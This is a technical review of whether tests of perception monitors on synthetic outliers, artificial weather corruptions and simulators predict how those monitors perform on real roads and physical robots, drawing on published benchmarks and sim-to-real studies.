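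Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of pasted strange objects, 70% of pasted familiar objects and 5% of familiar objects already in the photographs. The difference between the two groups of familiar objects shows that pasting causes many of the alarms. But subtracting 70 from 90 does not give the detection rate for real strange objects, because a monitor could react to both the pasting artefacts and the strangeness of the same object. If artefacts alone would trigger alarms for 70% of the pasted strange objects, strangeness alone could trigger them for anywhere from 20% to 90%. If the two causes act independently, the figure is about 67%, since 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.9.

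In a stricter version, the tester regenerates a car that is already in the photograph, at the same place and size. The tester can also regenerate an empty patch of road, and any new alarm there must come from the processing. Developers can use the same idea in training by pasting in familiar objects and labelling them as normal, so that detecting pasted pixels doesn't help the monitor.

This control is necessary even when the generated images look realistic. *ASBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated defects for industrial inspection, found no correlation between standard quality measures for the generated images and how well the resulting detectors worked. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the internal representations of generated and real defects. For metal nuts, the generated defects formed a separate group, while most of the real ones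 lay among the normal parts. The detector's AUROC on whole images was 0.66 and rose to 0.84 when the researchers added one real example of each defect type to the training data. For hazelnuts, the generated and real defects overlapped, and training on generated ones worked well.

### Synthetic images as minimum checks

Synthetic outliers are also useful for tests that any reasonable monitor should pass. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) presents a set of simple synthetic images, such as plain colours and noise, which it calls unit tests. It pairs them with NINCO, a set of photographs that were individually checked for objects of known classes. The checks were needed because, in some common test sets of "unknown" photographs, more than half the images showed such an object.

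A unit test checks one small function of a program. A failed test means there is a defect, but a program that passes all its unit tests can still fail in use. Suppose 99% of good monitors and 90% of bad ones pass a test, and that a monitor is equally likely to be good or bad before the test. Passing raises the probability that it is good only from 50% to 52%, while failing lowers it to 9%.

The 2019 Fishyscapes results fit this pattern. Blum and colleagues evaluated 11 scores, including variants of the same method. The four with the lowest average precision on the pasted objects in Static were also the four lowest on the real objects in Lost and Found, although the margin to the fifth-lowest there was tiny. Among the other seven, average precision on real objects ranged from 3.0 to 34.3. Testing on pasted objects therefore identified the weak methods but hardly distinguished between the rest.

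For a lane keeper, such checks could include one camera image of a single colour and another with a large sofa pasted into the lane ten metres ahead. A failure is informative only if a person can easily see the object and the monitor is supposed to report it. A monitor that checks only the road surface has not failed if it does not report a boat pasted into the sky.

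## Whether results on corruptions carry over to real conditions

A result in artificial fog can carry over to real fog in three respects: the perception network's accuracy, the share of its errors that the monitor catches, and which of several monitors does best.

Most published evidence concerns accuracy, which can carry over to real conditions even when error detection does not. For example, artificial and real fog might cause errors equally often, but a monitor that checks for missing edges could flag every uniformly greyed artificial frame and accept real frames in which the road just ahead is still sharp.

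### How studies measure agreement

Researchers typically run many networks on both an artificial and a real test, then calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. If network i scores x_i on the artificial test and y_i on the real one, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no linear relationship.

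The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. If d_i is the difference between network i's two ranks and there are n networks without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, if five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in artificial fog and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in real fog, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

A few extreme networks can make the Pearson correlation misleading. In one example from *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), several networks with very low accuracy produced a good linear fit (R² = 0.912), although the Spearman correlation was only 0.475.

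Neither measure captures the level of performance. If every network loses 10 percentage points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, both correlations are 1.

### Segmentation networks in real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Each network was tested on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of real road scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the mean intersection over union, a measure of the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over all classes.

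The last column of the table is a rough calculation. It assumes that the paper's 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes are independent. Many of them share components, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
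| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers do not need to photograph those conditions. The rows for fog and night do not support this. A straight line fitted to the snow results would explain 75% of the variance in the real snow results (0.867²), but the figure is 12% for fog and 7% for brightness and night. A team choosing a network for a foggy region would therefore learn little from the suite's fog corruption. The paper also says that corruptions are not reliable for every condition.

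Artificial frost, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the networks may find frost and real fog somewhat similar. Another possible explanation is that some networks are better than others on almost any image. The study correlates the scores themselves, so a network's quality on clear images affects its scores in both artificial and real weather. For example, if two networks score 60 and 80 on clear images, and each loses a fifth of its score in any bad weather, artificial or real, they score 48 and 64 on both tests. The correlation is then perfect, although neither network is more robust than the other.

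The networks range from U-Net, a 2015 design, to designs from 2023, and such a wide spread in quality tends to raise the correlation. Results on corruptions are therefore likely to be a weaker guide for a team choosing between three recent networks of similar quality.

ACDC makes it possible to remove much of this effect because it pairs each adverse image with a clear-weather image of the same place. A tester could compare each network's drop in performance between the two images with its drop when a corruption is added. The corruption suite contains no rain, so real rain would still have no direct counterpart.

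### Why fog and night transfer poorly

The suite's fog reduces contrast by the same factor across the whole picture, whereas real fog reduces it more with distance. Suppose network A needs 30% of the original contrast to recognise a lane line and network B needs 20%. The table compares what each network can recognise under the two kinds of fog, using the suite's fog formula and the standard model of haze.

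| Fog | Contrast left | Network A sees | Network B sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite, severity 1 | 40% everywhere | All lines | All lines |
| Suite, severity 3 | 29% everywhere | No lines | All lines |
| Real, visibility 100 m | Falls with distance | Lines up to 40 m | Lines up to 54 m |

The test does not show the difference between the networks at severity 1. At severity 3 it exaggerates that difference, because a 14-metre gap in range shows up as total failure for one network and no failure for the other.

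In real fog, a network may infer the far end of a lane from the clearly visible part just ahead of the car. The suite's fog does not test this ability. Its cloud patches also add texture that uniform fog lacks, so a network that mistakes this texture for objects scores worse because of a weakness that may not matter on the road. Networks can therefore rank differently in the two kinds of fog even when their average error rates are similar.

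The suite's brightness corruption does not represent night, because it makes the image lighter. Reversing its sign would not produce a night image either. A pixel that collects N electrons has random noise of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N and drops to a tenth when the light drops to a hundredth. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but a car at 50 km/h moves 3 centimetres in 2 milliseconds and 28 centimetres in 20, so nearby markings blur. Headlights make part of the road bright and leave the rest nearly black, while oncoming lights saturate parts of the image.

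A synthetic corruption can be useful without looking realistic. Agnihotri and colleagues note that artificial and real snow images look different to a person, yet results on the two had the highest correlation. To rank networks, it is enough that the same ones cope well with both, but this has to be checked even when the synthetic images look realistic.

### A tracker chosen on artificial darkness

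In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) asked whether results on corruptions would lead an engineer to choose the right system. They tested monocular SLAM, in which software uses a single camera's images to work out the camera's path while mapping its surroundings. Of their three systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM use learned networks to match points between images, while ORB-SLAM2 matches hand-designed features.

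The test used 115 corrupted versions of one driving sequence. Some had the usual image-wide changes, some had effects that depend on scene depth or camera physics, and some combined two effects, such as rain and reduced contrast. The error measure was the distance between estimated and true positions, after aligning the two paths.

The kind of corruption changed which learned tracker looked better. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with image-wide corruptions. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with depth-aware or physically based effects, and in 14 of 15 with combined effects. A team that tested only on the easy-to-generate image-wide corruptions would probably have picked DPVO.

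Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined effects with real recordings from the 4Seasons dataset. The table shows which tracker had the smaller error and by how much.

| Artificial effect | Real recording | Better on artificial data | Better on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog with contrast | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
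| Brightness with contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The evening result fits the explanation above. Thomas and colleagues point out that global changes to brightness and contrast leave out automatic exposure, sensor noise, uneven lighting, headlights and motion blur. As severity rose, DPVO's errors followed exactly the same order under the artificial low-light effect as under brightness with contrast, but neither was a good guide to results on a real evening.

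Three conditions are too few to say how often the ranking carries over. With two trackers, a coin toss for each condition would pick the real winner in at least two of the three half the time. The real recordings also came from different routes and a different camera, and each condition had a single run. On uncorrupted recordings, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so the route could have caused either the agreement or the reversal.

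Under corruption, ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path in 39 of 101 attempts, a failure that is easy to detect. The two learned trackers always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 metres off under the depth-aware and combined effects. A monitor tested on ORB-SLAM2 could therefore score well by detecting missing output, then miss these errors when the team switches to a learned tracker.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

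Testers can improve their choice of corruptions even if they do not know which shifts a network will meet. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps. Two corruptions overlap strongly if training a network on either one also makes it robust to the other. The researchers then grouped the corruptions into six categories, including spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions.

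They generated 1,000 random selections of corruptions for each combination of the number of categories and the number of corruptions per category. Across 21 image classifiers, they correlated the drop in accuracy on each selection with the drop on five natural test sets: new ordinary photographs, objects from unusual viewpoints, images that earlier classifiers got wrong, sketches, and artistic renditions. The study used drops from clean accuracy instead of raw scores, so good performance on clean images alone could not produce the correlation.

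| Selection | Number of corruptions | Mean Pearson correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 each | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted the natural results almost as well as twelve from four categories. When Laugros and colleagues made selections of 12 less balanced, replacing corruptions so that some categories had many more members than others, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. In the standard suite, seven of the 15 corruptions are noise or blur, so handling fine texture well raises a network's score on several of them.

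The improvement is modest. The standard suite and its companion set of image sequences had mean correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. Both predicted the loss on ImageNet-V2, which repeats the collection of the original ImageNet photographs, better than the new selections did. None of the natural sets represents weather, so the results do not show that a balanced suite predicts performance when driving in fog. They support using varied corruptions when future shifts are unknown. A carmaker that knows its vehicles will meet fog still needs a good fog test, and colour distortions would not replace it.

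### Estimating accuracy without labels

Methods that estimate a network's accuracy from unlabelled images are closer to monitoring, because they use many of the same signals, such as confidence and feature distances. ODP-Bench compares ten of these methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, it calculates the Spearman correlation between a method's scores for the networks and their true accuracy. A value near 1 means that the method ranks the networks in nearly the same order as their true accuracy does.

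The table shows the average correlation for some of the datasets. On most datasets, the correlation for one of the ten methods, Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE), has the opposite sign from the others because its score falls when accuracy rises. This lowers the published averages, so the last column leaves MDE out.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | All ten methods | Without MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions of small photographs | 0.746 | 0.92 |
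| ImageNet-C | Corruptions at severity 5 | 0.576 | 0.70 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruptions at severity 5 | 0.473 | 0.56 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.705 | 0.87 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints | 0.620 | 0.76 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.328 | 0.36 |
| TerraInc | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.157 | 0.23 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The averages show this tendency, with a mean of 0.63 on the four corruption datasets and 0.36 on the other 25. MDE's sign makes the gap look smaller, since leaving MDE out raises the average for CIFAR-10-C by 0.18 but for TerraInc by only 0.07.

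ObjectNet and NICO++, however, are clear exceptions. Both contain real photographs, yet the methods did better on them than on ImageNet-C. Severity explains some of the difference, because Yu and colleagues used only the strongest corruptions for ImageNet-C, and the one method they examined at all five severities became less reliable as severity rose. They also suggest that NICO++ is easier because its new backgrounds change the images without much changing how images relate to labels. The kind and size of the change seem to matter, as well as whether it is artificial.

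The methods did particularly badly where networks had learned a misleading clue. In a set of portraits, for instance, networks that associated blond hair with women confidently classified blond men as not blond. A confidence-based monitor would miss such errors too, and adding noise or blur to the portraits would not reveal that the networks relied on this clue.

In the published figures, the ranking of methods carries over better from ImageNet-C than from CIFAR-10-C. With MDE excluded, the ranking of the other nine methods on CIFAR-10-C has a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with their ranking on iWildCam and 0.05 with their ranking on TerraInc. For the ImageNet-C ranking, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.33. On CIFAR-10-C, all nine methods score between 0.82 and 0.99, so small differences decide their order. COTT, which compares the labels a network predicts with those in the validation data,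 came second there but had a slightly negative correlation on TerraInc. The kind of shift is not the only possible cause of these changes in ranking, because the networks also differ between datasets.

All ten methods estimate accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a monitor has to judge each input. Average Thresholded Confidence, one of the better methods, sets a confidence threshold on labelled data and takes the share of new images above it as the estimated accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 road images are above the threshold, and the network gets 70 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20 right. The estimate of 80% is correct, but a monitor that rejected the 20 low-confidence images would miss half of the 20 errors, and half of its alarms would be false. Even a perfect result on ODP-Bench would therefore not show how well the monitor detects errors.

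### Monitors on artificial and real weather

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on both artificial and real bad weather. The monitors extract features with a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad collections of images, and estimate how common similar features were in ordinary driving images. They compute this score without using the perception network being monitored.

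The table shows results for monitors that estimate this density with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the features into a simple known distribution. Each figure is the share of bad-weather images that raise no alarm when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better.

| Foundation model (version) | Artificial fog, light | Artificial fog, dense | Real fog | Artificial rain | Real rain | Real night |
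|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 36% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 35% | 2% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 21% | 4% | 4% | 22% | 23% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52% | 9% | 35% | 0% | 58% | 27% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83% | 54% | 46% | 35% | 58% | 31% |

In dense artificial fog, the DINO monitor missed fewer images than the CLIP monitor. In real fog, the DINO monitor missed 35% and the CLIP monitor 4%. The artificial test underestimated DINO's miss rate and overestimated CLIP's, so no single factor would correct both estimates.

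Keser and colleagues publish weather results for eight versions, two of each model. When all eight are ranked by the share of images missed, the Spearman correlation is 0.60 between dense artificial fog and real fog, but only 0.16 between artificial and real rain. These values are imprecise because there are only eight versions, selected as the two best of each model. They suggest that artificial fog was a better guide to real conditions than artificial rain, unlike in the study of segmentation networks. A corruption may predict accuracy well but not the detection of unusual images, or the reverse.

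The artificial rain images show drops on the lens, whereas Keser and colleagues explain that ACDC's rain images mostly show conditions after the rain, such as wet roads. If a monitor detects every image with drops on the lens but misses a third of those with wet roads, falling rain may not be the cause of the misses. A test report should therefore state which physical effects appear in the images, such as drops, streaks, spray or reflections.

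According to the longer version of the paper, the monitors also learned what is ordinary from different images, using clear Cityscapes images for the artificial tests and clear ACDC images for the real ones. The shorter version describes the Cityscapes set-up for both. If the monitors learned only from Cityscapes, they could have flagged ACDC images because of the different camera and location, and the good results in real fog would be weaker evidence that they detect fog. Using ACDC's own clear images as the reference rules out this explanation, but the artificial and real tests then differ in their reference images as well as their weather.

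The comparison with seven established monitoring methods used only artificial weather. Six of them did poorly in dense artificial fog, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.69. The seventh, GradNorm, which uses the gradients of the perception network, reached 0.98, close to the best foundation model's 1.00. The benchmark does not show how these methods would rank in real fog.

Data described as "real-world" can still contain artificial weather. The unified driving benchmark that counts artificial weather as out-of-distribution compared nine detectors on simulated images and real photographs. In both cases, the researchers produced the unusual images themselves, using three weather transformations and four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. Detectors based on distances between features did best overall, closely followed by those based on density,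 while the results of autoencoders and other generative methods varied more. This ranking was stable across simulated and photographed roads, but the benchmark did not test whether it would hold in real fog.

These two benchmarks measure how well a monitor detects unusual images, not how well it detects the network's errors. One experiment by Keser and colleagues relates unusual images to errors on real data. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes, tested them on a dataset of Indian roads, and discarded the images that their best monitor scored as most unusual. The table shows the results for two of the three networks.

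| Images kept | ResNet-50: mean overlap | ResNet-50: mean class accuracy | ResNet-101: mean overlap | ResNet-101: mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 62.8 | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 63.6 | 46.8 | 65.8 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 64.8 | 48.4 | 66.5 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 65.2 | 50.5 | 66.4 |

Discarding images at random would leave these scores about the same on average, so the monitor did provide some information about real errors. But discarding three quarters of the images raised ResNet-50's class accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, and for ResNet-101 the last step brought no further gain. The same monitor had missed none of the images in dense artificial fog, so it detected a corruption almost perfectly but gave only a weak signal of errors on real roads.

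This experiment has no matching test on synthetic corruptions, so it cannot show how much worse a monitor detects errors on real images than on corrupted ones. ACDC's labels and image pairs would allow that comparison. A tester could add synthetic fog to the clear image of each place, run the same network and monitor on the synthetic and real foggy images, and count the errors the monitor catches in each. The monitor's threshold would have to be the same for both, because a new threshold for the real images would hide a change in the alarm rate.

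## Whether results in simulation carry over to physical vehicles

A simulator replaces the vehicle as well as the images, so its results can fail to carry over for more reasons than results on corrupted images can. The reality gap is engineers' term for the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the real world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides it into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference in how simulated and physical vehicles respond to the same command. Together they produce the behaviour gap, which is the difference in how the vehicles drive.

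The perception gap affects a perception monitor directly, because the monitor computes its score from the images or from the network's response to them. The actuation gap matters less directly, by changing where the car is when it takes the next image and how much time passes between an alarm and a failure. At the same throttle, the simulated model car in this study covered 30% more ground than the real one, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. An alarm one metre before an obstacle would leave the simulated car about 23% less time than the real one. The behaviour gap determines which perception errors end in a crash, and therefore which alarms count as correct when the tester labels alarms by whether the car crashes.

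### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same tests on a 1:16 scale physical car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy. The physical track is indoors, 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and has no traffic. The researchers matched the virtual camera's field of view, height and frame rate to the real camera and laid a photograph of the real track on the simulated floor.

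The study tested three networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each was trained twice, once on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the real track. All six trained networks then drove 50 ordinary laps without leaving the road.

Stocco and colleagues distorted the camera stream while the car was driving, using 19 digital corruptions at five severities. They tested three networks, for a total of 285 configurations, and ran each for one lap in simulation and one on the physical car. A completed lap scored 0. The car scored 2 to 6 points if it left the road and recovered, and 11 to 15 if it did not recover, with more points the earlier this happened. The score was the same in simulation and on the physical car in 165 configurations (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%).

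The table adds up the published counts for the three networks and shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the road.

| Corruption family | Laps per world | Completed in simulation | Completed by the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression, pixelation, stretching | 45 | 30 | 35 |
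| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The number of failures hardly differed, at 197 in simulation and 206 on the track, but those on the track were more serious. The simulated car recovered from 45 of its failures and the physical car from only 15. The physical car did much worse under blur and changes of lighting but slightly better under the other three families, so no single factor would convert the simulated failure rates into physical ones.

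Simulation and the physical track agree more closely than the 58% suggests when laps are classed only as successes or failures. In a separate breakdown, Stocco and colleagues report that 25 of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation failed on the track (their overall counts imply 88 simulated successes). Combined with the totals, this gives agreement on success or failure in about 85% of configurations, compared with 59% expected by chance. About 91% of simulated failures also occurred on the track, and about 88% of physical failures had also occurred in simulation.

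Most of the failures that the simulator missed came from DAVE-2, the network that failed the fewest laps overall. Of its 37 successes in simulation, 16 became failures on the physical vehicle, compared with one of 19 for Epoch. A pass in simulation was least reliable for the best network, which is the one a team would usually deploy, though three networks are too few to establish a general rule.

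The study has three limits as evidence about monitors. The corruptions were digital in both simulation and the physical tests, so the results do not show how real fog would affect the car. Each network had separate training data for the two settings, so the comparison does not show how a network or monitor trained in simulation would perform on a physical vehicle. There was only one lap per configuration, so it is unknown how often the physical car would have repeated its result, and some of the disagreement between the two settings may be due to chance.

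A simulator can also overstate failures. Stocco and colleagues tested adversarial patterns designed to push the steering to one side. In 36 pairs of runs, the physical car did better than its simulated twin in 16 and never did worse. The Chauffeur driving model failed in eight of 12 simulated runs and in none of the 12 physical ones. The researchers suggest that natural variation in real images disrupts such finely calculated patterns.

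### Uncertainty on the twin and on the car

On ordinary laps, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable. However, the physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, and its networks were more uncertain. A tester who compared only steering angles would miss these differences and conclude that the simulator was faithful. The researchers measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, as the variance of the steering angle over repeated passes through the network. The increase in uncertainty from simulation to the physical car was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

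This increase in scores causes false alarms on the car if a team sets the alarm threshold on the twin. Suppose the scores of ordinary frames follow a normal curve that shifts upwards on the physical car. By convention, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is small and a shift of 0.8 is large.

| Shift on the physical car | False alarms if the threshold gave 5% in simulation | False alarms if it gave 1% |
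|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| Small (0.2) | 7% | 1.7% |
| Large (0.8) | 20% | 6% |

At the car's 21 frames a second, a rate of 20% means about four false alarms every second. The AUROC might not reveal this.

The number of passes per image also matters. Stocco and colleagues used 64 in simulation but only 16 on the car, whose computer has little memory. Fewer passes make each variance estimate noisier but do not raise the average, so they do not explain the higher uncertainty. If every image had the same true uncertainty, 5% of the 64-pass estimates would exceed a threshold set 31% above the true value, compared with about 19% of the 16-pass estimates. A tester should therefore run the monitor in simulation with settings that the vehicle's computer can handle.

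The level of uncertainty did not carry over from simulation to the track, but the ranking of laps by uncertainty partly did. From the 86 laps that had succeeded in simulation, the researchers selected the 42 with above-median simulated uncertainty for a physical test. On the track, 21 of these failed, compared with four of the other 44. The selection therefore included 21 of the 25 failures, while a random choice of 42 laps would have included about 12.

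This shortcut missed four failures, which the paper reports as 5% of all 86 laps, but they are 16% of the failures. The selection also worked unevenly, since eight of the nine laps it picked for Epoch did not fail. It helps a team decide what to test on the track, but because it averages uncertainty over a whole lap, it does not show that an alarm would have come before the car left the road.

### Failures that only real sensor data reproduced

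To find out which part of the gap causes such differences, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same type of model car, with a camera and a depth sensor, in setups between simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives around a room while a tracking system measures its position, and the driving software receives images that the simulator renders from that position. In mixed reality, the software receives the real sensor data with rendered objects added.

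The tests covered an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that groups nearby points in the depth data to find obstacles, then plans a path around them. Neither system failed with easy obstacles. The table shows the failures in the harder tests.

| Test | System | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in and after a curve | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
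| Obstacles in and after a curve | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The researchers then gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car now completed all eight runs, which suggests that perception caused its four earlier failures. With so few runs, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time if the true positions made no difference. But the obstacles also appeared late in the real depth data, which is a plausible cause of the failures.

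Testing a monitor on these simulated runs would give a misleading result with either system. The modular system made no serious perception errors in simulation, so the monitor would have nothing to catch and the residual hazard would be zero. The end-to-end network was trained on real images and failed on the rendered ones. A monitor calibrated on real images would probably flag every rendered frame as unusual. The tester would then record that it caught all five failures, although the real car never failed on that course.

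Using a real vehicle did not solve this problem while the images were still rendered. On a structural similarity index, where identical images score 1, rendered camera images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed images scored 0.93. The mixed images scored high partly because most of each one is the real image. Even so, the failures were much more closely associated with the sensor data than with the vehicle's dynamics, so a team with a limited budget for testing a perception monitor should spend it on real sensor data first.

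A monitor may react to the edge or texture of an obstacle that mixed reality adds, as it may with pasted outliers. The rendered obstacles also don't align exactly with real ones. With two obstacles 160 centimetres away, the rendered and real outlines overlapped by only 29%. The study added obstacles and lane lines, not weather, and did not test any monitors. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that developers have assessed many current monitors only in simulators, and recommend these hybrid set-ups as a next step.

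### What a pass in simulation is worth

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illarramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports how well a simulator predicts failures of a small wheeled robot. A network steers the robot along a taped track using camera images. The researchers searched for noise patterns that push the robot off course. Each pattern has up to ten round patches, which together cover less than 10% of the image. From 600 patterns, they chose 60 to test on the physical robot, and 30 of these patterns had caused a failure in simulation.

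They ran each pattern twice in simulation and once on the robot, then compared each simulated run with the physical one:

| | Robot failed | Robot stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| No failure in simulation | 28 | 31 |

The simulator's precision was 0.95 (58 of 61), and its recall was 0.674 (58 of 86). The 28 missed failures are comparisons, and each pattern appears twice, so they come from at least 14 patterns.

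The recall depends on the mix of patterns that failed and passed in simulation, which the researchers fixed by choosing equal numbers of each. If 70% of the patterns failed in simulation, which is about the typical rate for their search, and the agreement in each row of the table stayed the same, recall would be 82%. If only 10% failed in simulation, it would be 18%. The share of simulated passes that failed on the robot, 47%, does not depend on this mix, so it is the better figure to compare with the model car.

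| Study | Simulated failures that also occurred physically | Simulated passes that failed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues, model car | About 91% | 29% |
| Sohail and colleagues, wheeled robot | 95% | 47% |

In both studies, a failure in simulation was strong evidence of a physical failure, but a pass was only weak evidence of safety. An exception was the end-to-end network in the mixed-reality study, whose five simulated failures were all artefacts. It had learned only from real images but drove on rendered ones, whereas the model car's networks had learned from images of the world they drove in.

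Some of the robot's extra failures may be unrelated to the simulator's realism. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was a U shape with tight turns, which gave the robot less room to recover. The definitions of failure also differed. In simulation, the robot failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road, whereas on the physical track it failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see the line.

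When a pattern caused failures both in simulation and on the physical robot, the two times to failure had a correlation of 0.62. The very small p-value that Sohail and colleagues report is consistent with 58 data points, so it seems to count the two simulated runs of each pattern separately, although they share one physical run. With about 30 independent patterns, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The order of severity carried over to some extent, but the physical robot generally failed earlier, so a monitor's lead time measured in this simulation would be too long.

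Failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce also limit what a monitor test can show. Suppose the simulator reproduces 67% of the failures that occur in reality, and a monitor catches 95% of those. The test doesn't measure how the monitor handles the remaining third, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from 64%, if it catches none of them, to 97%, if it catches them all.

### Monitors moved from simulation to hardware

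A few researchers have trained a monitor in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, did this with a mathematical guarantee on the monitor's error rate. Their monitor is a network that looks at recent images and predicts whether the robot is about to fail. Its error rate is the share of runs with either a missed failure or a false alarm. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

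error rate in new environments ≤ error rate in training + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training moved the monitor from a starting point fixed beforehand. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a monitor that changed a lot to fit its training data. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the last term adds at least 2.2 percentage points, even if KL is zero. The guarantee is based on whole runs, so similarity between neighbouring frames does not affect it. But it applies only to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, which were simulated.

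The researchers tested a small drone that avoids obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the monitor has to warn ten frames ahead.

| Test | Guaranteed error rate | Error rate in simulation | Errors on hardware | Failures missed on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
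| Arm, best controller | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Arm, middle controller | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 |
| Arm, weakest controller | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 12 |

The drone's monitor missed none of 11 crashes, but with so few crashes the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 24%. The drone tests also left out most of the gap between simulated and real perception. A motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and software generated artificial depth images from these positions, so the monitor never received data from a real depth camera. Farid and colleagues also narrowed the gap in actuation by using recordings of the drone's actual manoeuvres in the simulation.

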